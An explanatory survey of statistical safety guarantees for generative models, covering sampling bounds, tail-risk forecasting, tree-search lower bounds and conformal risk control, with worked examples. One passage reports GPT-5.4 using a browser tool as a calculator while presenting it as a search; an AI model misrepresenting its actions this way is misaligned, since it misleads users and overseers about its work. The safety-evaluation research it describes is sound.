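# Statistical safety guarantees for generative models through sampling and selection

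## What does it mean to guarantee a distribution of outputs?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or code by drawing at random from a probability distribution it has learned from examples, so a chatbot may give different answers to the same question. A statistical safety guarantee is a mathematical statement about how often the model's outputs have some property, for instance that at most 1 answer in 1,000 gives dangerous advice. Some methods obtain these guarantees through sampling and selection. They draw outputs from the model, choose among them by a fixed rule, and sometimes return no answer. The model before any selection is called the base model.

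### From a prompt to a distribution

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A random draw picks one token, and the process repeats until the draw lands on an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, set out. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to y_L:

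p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

If "No" has probability 0.6 as the first token, and the end marker then has probability 0.5, the one-word answer "No" has probability 0.3. Every possible answer has a probability calculated this way, and these probabilities sum to 1. The distribution depends on the user's prompt, but it also depends on any system prompt the developer places before it and on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw.

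Sampling from this distribution is easy, but writing it out in full is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) argue for certifying the whole distribution, since a model can look safe in a handful of sampled answers and still put non-negligible probability on harmful ones that a small sample seldom includes.

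### One output or all of them

A proof checker makes it possible to guarantee a single output. *P3* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes verified code generation, in which a language model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a machine-checkable proof that the program meets it. For a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list, the specification requires that the returned value belong to the list and that no element exceed it. If the checker accepts the proof, the program is correct on every non-empty list, including untested ones. This guarantee does not depend on how many bad programs the model would have written on other draws.

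*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) shows why a proof checker cannot settle whether the specification captures what the user wanted, and it treats the gap between intent and specification as a separate, hard evaluation problem. If the specification did not require the value to belong to the list, for example, the checker would also accept a program that adds up the absolute values of all the elements.

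Most requests to an assistant come with no specification. For example, nobody has a complete formal definition of harmful medical advice, so no checker can certify a reply as it can certify a program. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) therefore defines reliability for the distribution of outputs rather than for individual outputs. Each prompt x has a violation probability R(x), the chance that a newly sampled output is invalid, and the aim is to keep the frequency of violations under a stated budget.

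Under a cap of 1 in 1,000, at most 10 in every 10,000 answers will be unsafe on average, but any particular answer may still be unsafe. If a system sits exactly at the cap and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 1,000 requests is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Systems that handle many requests therefore need much lower failure rates. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) give the example of a deployer who handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year. That is one failure in about 315 million requests, and they suggest a limit on the order of one in a billion.

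### The parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee of this kind limits the probability of some event, usually that the output falls in the unsafe set U, the set of outputs that count as harmful for the prompt. This probability, p(U), is the sum of p(y) over all outputs y in U, and it is the simplest case of risk, the expected value of a loss. The certificate of Emde and colleagues instead limits the probability of each forbidden reply separately. The total risk can still be high, because a hundred million forbidden replies with a probability of one in a billion each would add up to a risk of 10%. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, note that a set of unsafe outputs leaves out harms that arise over several interactions and harms to society at large.

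A guarantee also depends on what it treats as random. This can include the prompt a user sends, the tokens the model samples, and the calibration set, which is the labelled prompts and outputs that developers use to set a threshold. Nazeri and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and treat only the model's sampling as random. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies the error rate of an automated safety judge over prompts and answers drawn together, so a failure can come from either an awkward prompt or an unlucky draw. Wadhwa and colleagues first derive limits for each prompt, then make a statistical statement about the fraction of a population of prompts that is risky.

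Many guarantees carry a confidence level, 1 − δ, because a labelled sample can be unrepresentative by chance. This level is the probability, over all the samples the developers might have collected, that the procedure yields a true bound. The guarantee "With 95% confidence, at most 1 answer in 1,000 is unsafe" therefore involves two failure rates. The procedure has a 5% chance of yielding a false bound, and if the bound is true, up to 0.1% of answers may still be unsafe.

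Other guarantees have no separate confidence level and also average over the calibration sets. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a bound on the overall expected loss from a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data. If 19 of 20 equally likely calibration sets lead to a system with a risk of 0.5%, and the twentieth leads to one with a risk of 10.5%, the average risk is exactly 1%. A promise of "1% on average" is then true, even though one deployer in twenty is running the system with a 10.5% risk. A promise of "at most 1%, with 99% confidence" would be false, because only 95% of the calibration sets keep the risk at or below 1%.

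These guarantees assume that the calibration data represent the system in use. Lamb and colleagues require that the model's weights, the decoding procedure, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts all stay the same between certification and deployment. If any of them changes, the certificate must be recomputed. Calibration methods usually assume exchangeability, meaning that any reordering of the calibration cases and the new case has the same joint probability. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, as do cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. Requests from before and after the appearance of a new jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a model's safety training) do not, because the later ones differ systematically from the earlier ones. Campos and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for many language applications,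 since each token depends on the tokens before it. Exchangeability is more plausible for whole requests from different users than for the words of one answer.

Finally, somebody or something has to decide what counts as unsafe. Nazeri and colleagues call this the safety oracle, which can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. In *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), the oracle is a guardrail model, a classifier that screens outputs, and the risk is 1 minus the score that the guardrail gives to "safe". The resulting bound depends on the guardrail's scores, so a harmful answer that the guardrail scores as harmless counts as harmless, however tight the bound. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge the same dependence in their own guarantees.

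The difficulty remains with human labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators apply a developer's safety policy differently because some misunderstand the task, the wording is ambiguous, or they hold different views of harm. These differences can be large compared with the harm rates in question. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one annotator marked 103 answers as harmful and another marked 161 from the same collection.

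### Every prompt, or the average prompt

A guarantee that the average risk across prompts is at most 1% still allows a much higher risk on some prompts. Suppose a health assistant gives unsafe answers to 100 of 10,000 requests, an average risk of 1%. Of these requests, 9,800 are routine and account for 20 of the unsafe answers, while the other 200 ask about drug doses for children and account for 80. The risk is then about 0.2% on routine requests and 40% on dosing requests. A parent with a dosing question faces the 40% risk, and so does anyone who has learned which questions make the assistant fail and sends only those.

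The averaged form is a marginal guarantee. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, warn that it does not rule out an unlucky batch of calibration data or a subgroup that fares systematically worse than the rest. Calibration also cannot give an exact guarantee for each individual prompt from a finite sample without strong assumptions, as *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes. Intuitively, a new prompt has no labelled cases of its own, and other prompts' cases are informative about it only if one assumes that similar prompts lead to similar behaviour.

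Guarantees for single prompts also exist, but they are derived differently. Nazeri et al. study one prompt at a time, and their result applies only to that prompt. Emde et al. and Kalai et al. obtain bounds for every prompt, including hostile ones, by comparing the probabilities that different models assign to an output.

### A filtered assistant

Suppose an assistant answers 1% of ordinary requests unsafely, and a filter screens each answer before the user sees it. The filter is a verifier, the general term for any test, classifier, proof checker or model that accepts or rejects a candidate output. It accepts 5% of unsafe outputs (its miss rate) and 95% of safe outputs (its pass rate). When the filter rejects an answer, the assistant abstains, which means it returns nothing or a fixed refusal.

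Out of 10,000 requests, 100 produce unsafe answers, and the filter accepts 5 of them. The other 9,900 produce safe answers, and the filter accepts 9,405. Users therefore see 9,410 answers, and 590 requests end in abstention. The risk of showing an unsafe answer is 5 in 10,000 per request, or 1 in 2,000, and 5 in 9,410 per answer shown, or 1 in 1,882. These rates are close because the filter accepts most answers, but they could be far apart if it rejected nearly everything. Mohandas sets the budget on the rate among accepted outputs.

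Kalai and colleagues count abstention as safe. An assistant that never answers therefore has zero risk, so a risk figure means little without the abstention rate. Here the abstention rate is 5.9%, and 495 of the 590 rejected answers were safe. The convention also leaves out any harm from refusing to answer, such as when someone urgently needs to know what to do about an overdose.

### A bound for harms that nobody can describe

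One short piece of mathematics supports several of the stronger guarantees. Let p and q be two distributions over the same outputs, and let k be a number such that no output is more than k times as likely under q as under p. In symbols, q(y) ≤ k·p(y) for every output y. Then q(U) ≤ k·p(U) for every unsafe set U. The proof adds up the inequality over the members of U:

q(U) = Σ_{y∈U} q(y)

≤ Σ_{y∈U} k·p(y) = k·p(U).

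In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) use this fact with p as a model trained without access to some copyrighted work and U as the set of outputs that resemble the work too closely. They measure the ratio by its logarithm, and the logarithm of the smallest valid k is called the max-divergence, or Rényi divergence of order infinity.

The assumption does not mention the set U, so the conclusion holds without anyone having to list the unsafe outputs, train a classifier on them, or even be able to recognise one. If a trusted model p inserts a hidden security flaw in one program in a million, and k is 8, then q does so in at most 8 programs in a million, even if no reviewer could find the flaw. If the ratio bound holds for every prompt, so does the conclusion. However, the strength of the guarantee depends on how safe p is. If p has a 1% risk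 of producing an unsafe output, k = 8 allows q a risk of up to 8%, and k = 100 allows up to 100%, which is no guarantee.

Filtering also gives a ratio bound. Suppose a verifier accepts 94% of the base model's answers to a prompt, and the system redraws until an answer passes. In the resulting distribution, which Kang and colleagues call the restricted output distribution, rejected outputs have probability zero and each accepted output is 1/0.94 times as likely as before, so k is about 1.06. Whatever mistakes the verifier makes, this procedure cannot raise the probability of any kind of harm on that prompt by more than about 6% of its original value.

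### The families of methods

The simplest method draws many outputs and counts the unsafe ones. Conformal prediction and risk control use labelled calibration cases to set a threshold, and some versions return a set of answers or remove doubtful claims from a long answer. Rejection sampling draws outputs until a verifier accepts one. Best-of-n selection draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest reward model score, which is a proxy for true quality. The remaining methods compare probabilities, either against a trusted reference model or, in consensus sampling, across several models, some of which may be unsafe.

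## How rare can unsafe outputs be shown to be by sampling?

The most direct way to measure a model's risk is to sample answers, label each one safe or unsafe, and count the unsafe ones. If there are none, the sample limits how high the rate of unsafe answers can plausibly be, though it cannot prove that the rate is zero. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard method for calculating this limit in 1934. It holds for any sample size, provided the draws are independent and have the same probability of being unsafe.

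### The exact binomial bound

Let p be the unknown probability that an answer is unsafe. The probability that n independent answers are all safe is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks quickly as p grows. After a clean sample, the method rules out every value of p that would have made such a sample less likely than δ. The largest value left solves (1 − p)^n = δ, so the upper limit is:

p_max = 1 − δ^(1/n)

This limit is wrong only if the true p is above it and the sample still contains no unsafe outputs. For any such p, the probability of drawing such a sample is below δ, so the procedure gives a correct limit with confidence at least 1 − δ.

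If x of the n answers are unsafe, the upper limit is the value of p at which x or fewer unsafe answers would have probability δ:

Σ_{k=0}^{x} C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = δ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n answers are the unsafe ones.

With 3,000 clean answers and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.0998%, which still allows about 1,000 unsafe answers in a million requests. For small rates, the limit is approximately ln(1/δ)/n, or about 3/n at 95% confidence. A limit of one in a million therefore needs about 3 million clean answers. Raising the confidence to 99% increases that to only 4.6 million, while a limit ten times lower needs ten times as many answers. The limit of one in a billion that Emde and colleagues suggest would take about 3 billion clean answers. Collecting them at 10 requests per second, the traffic in their example, would take nine and a half years.

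These are minimum sample sizes, and a system that meets the target can easily fail the test. The filtered assistant shows an unsafe answer in 1 of 2,000 requests, well under a target of 1 in 1,000. Its chance of getting through 3,000 requests without an unsafe answer is only 22%, and one unsafe answer raises the limit to 0.158%. A larger test can tolerate some failures, since 10 unsafe answers in 20,000 requests give a limit of 0.085%. The developer must also choose the sample size in advance and report every test. If twenty versions of a system all have an unsafe rate exactly at the target, about one of them will pass by luck.

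### Small rates over many requests

If each request has probability p of an unsafe answer, the chance of at least one in m independent requests is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is exactly at the upper limit set by n clean answers, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in the next n requests is, by construction, 95%. So 3,000 clean answers in a row do not rule out a system that will probably give an unsafe answer within the next 3,000 requests.

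### One prompt or a population of prompts

The same formula can describe two different quantities, depending on how the answers are sampled. If a developer draws 3,000 answers to one prompt, the limit applies only to that prompt. If the developer draws 3,000 prompts at random from real traffic and takes one answer to each, the limit applies to the average risk over that traffic. Mixing the two designs can mislead, because a hundred answers to each of 30 random prompts also make 3,000 answers but contain only 30 independent draws from the traffic. Even if all 30 prompts were known to be perfectly safe, up to 9.5% of the traffic could still be risky at 95% confidence.

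A model that answers a prompt safely once may still give a harmful answer when sampled again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4 the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. An automated judge labelled the answers, and its mistakes accumulate as more answers are drawn. Over 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests that received only safe answers.

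An upper limit on the probability of harmful output for one prompt does not carry over to a paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without adversarial tricks. They estimated that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes about one time in a million. For the worst of the 25 rewrites, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19%.

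OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures the population rate by taking recent user conversations, removing the old model's last answer, and having the new model write a replacement. Even with about 1.3 million conversations in its study, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million samples.

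A large sample also doesn't correct for an unrealistic test, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong rate. In the same study, detailed in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the live product.

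### Adding up harmful branches

The binomial method also gives a lower limit on p, the value at which x or more unsafe answers would be improbable. This limit is zero when x is zero. Nazeri and colleagues point out that sampling from a well-trained model usually produces no unsafe answers, which leaves open whether the model can produce the harmful answer at all. They therefore calculate a lower bound from the model's token probabilities.

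All possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the probability of a path is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose the first token is "Sure" with probability 0.02, and a banned word follows it with probability 0.1. Every answer that starts this way is unsafe, so this path adds 0.002 to the probability of an unsafe output. If a search of the tree finds a separate unsafe path with probability 0.0003, the total is at least 0.0023, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

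This lower bound has no confidence level because it involves no sampling. The model computes the probabilities exactly, and unexplored branches can only add to the total. The search stops at the first harmful point on each branch, so it never counts the same answer twice.

The argument requires that once a partial answer counts as harmful, every continuation of it also counts as harmful. A list of banned words meets this condition because a word that has appeared stays in the answer. A human moderator's judgments may not meet it, since a moderator might flag "You can double the dose" but accept the answer if it continues "only if your doctor has told you to". If half the continuations of a branch are safe, adding the branch's whole probability to the sum overstates the risk, and the sum is no longer a valid lower bound.

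To find harmful branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt. The difference between the model's average internal activations on the two groups gives a direction associated with harm. The search then expands the partial answers that are both probable and close to that direction. A poor direction makes the bound weaker but still valid, because it affects only which partial answers the search expands.

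They gave sampling and tree search the same budget of about 1,000 generated tokens. These results are for temperature 1.0, with each token drawn from the model's 20 most probable choices:

| Model | Request | Unsafe share in sample | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | 0% | 0 to 28.4% | 3.05 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
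| Llama 3.2 3B | Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | 0% | 0 to 5.2% | 4.08 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | 0% | 0 to 6.8% | 2.24 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Methods of robbing a bank | 2.5% | 0.06 to 13.1% | 8.21 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Software for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 10% | 2.7 to 23.5% | 5.68 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first three rows, sampling found no harmful answers, while the tree search proved that they have positive probability. The lower bound for Llama 3.2 3B is about one answer in 2.5 million. For Phi-4 it is one in 33 trillion, which is too low to mean much in practice. The comparison also puts sampling at a disadvantage, since the interval widths imply that only about 11 complete answers were sampled from Phi-4 and 69 from Llama 3.2 3B.

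The last two rows show that a lower bound cannot establish safety, because the risk can be high even when the bound is tiny. On the Wi-Fi request, a tenth of the sampled answers were unsafe by the word list, yet the tree search gave a lower bound of less than one in a quadrillion because it missed most of the harmful branches. Lower bounds also cannot rank models, since they depend on the search settings. For Llama 3.1 8B and the bomb request, the bound was 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁷ with 10 token choices and 2.24 × 10⁻⁷ with 20.

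### How many answers before an unsafe one?

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025) predict how many answers a user could draw from a given prompt before the first unsafe one. If the prompt's unsafe rate is p, the first t answers are all safe with probability (1 − p)^t, and the average wait for an unsafe answer is 1/p. With p = 0.001, the average wait is 1,000 answers, but there is a 10% chance of an unsafe answer within the first 105. A lower bound that should hold 90% of the time is therefore about 105.

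In practice p is unknown, and many prompts yield no unsafe answer within any practical number of draws. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients' survival times exceed the length of the trial. Davidov and colleagues adapt their methods. They train a predictor of the waiting time until an unsafe answer on one group of prompts, then calibrate it on a second group so that the actual wait is shorter than the predicted bound for at most about 10% of new prompts. Computing the bound for a new prompt then takes one call to the predictor and no sampling.

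The sampling budget matters during calibration, because the developer may have to draw and label 1,000 answers to check a predicted wait of 1,000. Davidov and colleagues choose prompts at random for a full check and draw nothing for the others, since dividing the budget equally would leave many checks unfinished. They weight each chosen prompt by 1/π, where π is its probability of being chosen, so that it also represents similar prompts left out. With an average budget of 100 draws per prompt, their basic rule sets π to 0.1 for a prompt that needs 1,000 draws, which gives it a weight of 10 if it is chosen.

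Large weights make the result depend heavily on which prompts happen to be chosen. A second version therefore caps the predicted wait, which also caps the largest weight, γ. The third and best version chooses the probabilities that minimise the average weight within the budget. If no probability reaches 1, this makes π inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws required. A prompt that needs four times as many draws is then half as likely to be checked, compared with a quarter as likely under the basic rule.

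With n calibration prompts and confidence 1 − δ, they prove that the bound holds for at least this share of new prompts:

1 − α − √( (2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / n )

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 1B completed sentences from a collection of 99,442 prompts, and an automated classifier flagged toxic completions. The target was 90%, and with γ = 2 and about 19,900 calibration prompts, the formula guarantees about 85.6% at 95% confidence. The measured share stayed close to 90% at every budget tested and varied little over five runs. Without calibration, the predictor was too cautious on these data. On synthetic data with known risks, it missed the target, while the best version again came close to 90%.

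The cap also limits how rare the method can show unsafe outputs to be. With γ = 2, no bound can exceed twice the average number of draws per calibration prompt, and every cap in the toxicity experiment was below 2,400. Such budgets are too small to establish rates of one in a million. The guarantee is also marginal, so the 90% figure may not hold among the prompts with the longest predicted waits, which are the ones a developer would most like to trust. Davidov and colleagues note that the guarantee assumes independent prompts from one source, an assumption that jailbreak attempts can violate.

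### Forecasts from small samples

Other methods reach much smaller probabilities by adding assumptions about the unsampled part of the distribution. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that an answer to each test query shows some unwanted behaviour, then rank the queries by the score −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should follow a roughly straight line at the top of the ranking. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it, so they can use a test of 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 100,000.

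The forecasts were often useful. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 attempts at misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings for this task, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer or keyword, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set, and both sets of queries came from the same source.

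The ten highest scores don't guarantee that the line stays straight. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always defeats the model's training. A sample of 900 queries has a 98% chance of missing it, and the fitted line would then not reflect it. With 900 clean answers to random queries, we can only establish a binomial limit of 0.33%, but that limit's confidence level already allows for such unseen cases. Because the fitted line makes no such allowance, Nazeri and colleagues class the work of Jones and colleagues as empirical estimation without a guarantee. They class *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) the same way.

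Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often random inputs lead a model to output a particular token. They used very small models, with one, two or four layers, that always output their most probable token, and chose target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities using about 4 billion random inputs, but limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model. The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the rare token more likely, then weights each result to correct for the change in that input's probability. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations were less accurate, but both kinds beat ordinary sampling.

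Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers. They alter a model's activations to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer with probability 0.0001 under the original model and 0.2 under the altered one counts as 0.0005 each time it appears. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

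Importance sampling is unbiased, so its estimates are correct on average over many runs, but a single run can be badly wrong. For example, an estimator is unbiased if it returns zero in 999 runs out of 1,000 and a thousand times the true value in the other. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling over inputs often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the leading activation method tended to overestimate. They also note that before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton had adjusted them using true probabilities that a developer would not have.

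Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of more common ones. They keep the prompts that produce the longest answers, generate variations on them, and repeat the selection. They then multiply the proportions kept in each round to estimate the probability of the rare event. If three rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts, the estimate is 0.001. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. The prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the figures for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often users will see the behaviour.

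## How does calibration turn a score into a promised error rate?

Counting unsafe answers measures the risk of a system whose settings are already fixed. In calibration, a developer instead chooses an acceptable error rate and uses labelled examples to find a setting that meets it. The setting is usually a threshold on a score. For example, a safety classifier might give each answer a score between 0 and 1, and the filter accepts answers that score above the threshold. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. A classifier that gives 0.9 to answers that are safe only half the time can still support a valid guarantee, because calibration relies on how the labelled examples scored.

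### Ranking a new case among old ones

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. Its most widely used version, split conformal prediction, uses a calibration set that is separate from the model's training data. In the running example, split conformal prediction is one way to get a filter that accepts 5% of unsafe answers.

Suppose the developer collects 999 answers that reviewers have labelled unsafe. The filter gives each one a safety score. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as the threshold. The filter accepts only answers that score above this threshold, so it would let through 49 of the 999.

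If a new unsafe answer is exchangeable with these 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The filter wrongly accepts it only if it lands in the top 50 places, which happens with probability 50/1,000, or 5%. Tied scores can only lower this probability.

For n calibration scores and an error rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. A new case scores at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, and without ties this probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). In standard use, the score measures how badly a candidate label fits an input, and the system returns every label that scores at or below the threshold. The probability that the returned set contains the true label is called its coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos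 and Bates, 2021) emphasises that this guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of data.

Labeling answers for this calibration takes a lot of work. The assistant in the running example answers unsafely only 1% of the time, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 answers to find 999 unsafe ones. The procedure also doesn't guarantee a pass rate, because the calculation uses only unsafe answers.

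### Losses between 0 and 1

Some errors are worse than others, and an answer can be partly wrong. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to any loss between 0 and 1, such as a severity rating or the share of false claims in a long answer. The extension requires that the loss on each case never rises as the threshold tightens. A loss that counts harmful answers and scores refusals as zero meets this condition.

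Let L_i(λ) be the loss on calibration case i at threshold λ. The developer picks the loosest λ for which:

(L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With n = 999 and α = 5%, the total loss can be at most 49, which could be 49 complete errors or 98 half-errors. The added 1 is the worst possible loss, assigned to the new case.

The proof compares this threshold with λ′, the loosest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The developer can't compute λ′ without knowing the new case. Since the new case's loss is at most 1, any threshold that satisfies the rule also keeps this average at or below α, so the developer's threshold is at least as tight as λ′. The order of the cases doesn't affect λ′, so by exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore the average loss over all of them, which is at most α. A tighter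 threshold can't increase the loss, so the expected loss at the developer's threshold is also at most α.

For a yes-or-no loss, the rule gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction. Even with no errors in n calibration cases, it requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the error limit. A limit of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 calibration cases, and a limit of one in a million needs 999,999. With fewer cases, the system has to refuse everything. Kang and colleagues use calibration data either to calculate a risk bound for a given guardrail setting or to find the settings that meet a given risk.

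*CORA* (2026) applies the rule to an agent that operates mobile apps. The loss is 1 if the agent carries out a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and the user can set α to 1%. Blocked actions have zero loss but still count in the average, so the 1% limit applies to all proposed actions. If the agent carried out only a fifth of them, up to 5% of the actions it carried out could be harmful.

A developer may prefer to limit the share of errors among the answers that users see, but this share can rise as the threshold tightens. If 5 of 100 answers shown are wrong, and a tighter threshold removes 20 correct ones, the share rises from 5% to 6.25%. The proof does not cover such cases. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses that both rise and fall as the threshold tightens, for which the rule's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. They restore the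 guarantee by replacing each loss with the largest loss at that threshold or any tighter one, but this is useful only if the original loss nearly always falls. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes a more general approach, showing first that a falling loss makes the calibration procedure stable, and then that stability is enough to control the risk. Roughly, a procedure is stable if adding one more case barely changes its result, and this can also be true for other losses.

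### How unlucky can one calibration set be?

The promised 5% miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. The developer has only one, and the threshold set from it may give the filter a true miss rate above or below 5%.

If the scores are independent and have no ties, this true rate follows a Beta distribution. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) proves this by replacing each score with its percentile in the whole population. These percentiles are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the kth smallest of n such numbers has a Beta distribution. In the example, the miss rate has a Beta distribution with parameters 50 and 950. Its average is 5%, but it is above 5% for 48% of calibration sets and above 6.2% for one set in twenty. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the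 marginal guarantee fixes only the average of this distribution.

Experiments show the same spread. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the expected share of polyp pixels that a model misses in medical images. They repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data, calibrating on 1,000 images each time. The share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits. Some of that variation comes from measuring the share on only 781 other images.

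In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) make the stricter promise that the true risk is at most α with confidence 1 − δ. They calculate an upper confidence limit on the risk at each threshold, then choose the loosest threshold for which the limit is below α at that threshold and every tighter one.

For yes-or-no losses, they recommend the exact binomial limit. If the true miss rate were 5%, the probability of 38 or fewer errors in 999 cases would be 4.4%, and the probability of 39 or fewer would be 6.1%. At 95% confidence, the developer can therefore allow at most 38 errors instead of 49.

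This reduces the share of calibration sets that leave the true miss rate above 5% from 48% to 4.4%. The average miss rate falls from 5% to 3.9%, but the filter rejects more safe answers as a result. The extra confidence matters most for a developer who calibrates once and then serves millions of requests, because an unlucky threshold affects all of them. A developer who recalibrates every day on fresh data needs it less, because lucky and unlucky thresholds largely average out over a year.

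Other losses between 0 and 1 need more general limits, which are less precise. Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average loss, regardless of how the losses are distributed. In the example, this margin is 3.9 percentage points, so only 11 errors would be allowed. The empirical Bernstein bound uses a smaller margin when the losses vary little, and would allow 27 errors.

### Testing many settings

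The method of Bates and colleagues requires the risk to fall as the threshold tightens. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by testing each candidate setting separately against the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds α. The developer certifies the setting if the calibration results would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. This approach can control the share of errors among the answers shown, which the developer estimates using only the calibration cases that pass the threshold.

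Testing each setting separately at level δ is not enough, because every extra setting is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. If a developer tests 20 bad settings independently at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%.

The problem is smaller, though still present, for neighbouring thresholds on one filter, which accept mostly the same answers and so tend to pass or fail together. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims made by models that describe images, tests each threshold separately with a 10% risk limit and 90% confidence. For all of the thresholds at once, those tests support only a looser limit of 17%.

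The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of settings. With 20 settings, each must pass at a level of 0.25%, and the number of errors allowed in the example drops from 38 to 31. Fixed-sequence testing instead uses the full level δ for each test. The developer orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, usually from strictest to loosest, then tests them in that order and stops at the first failure.

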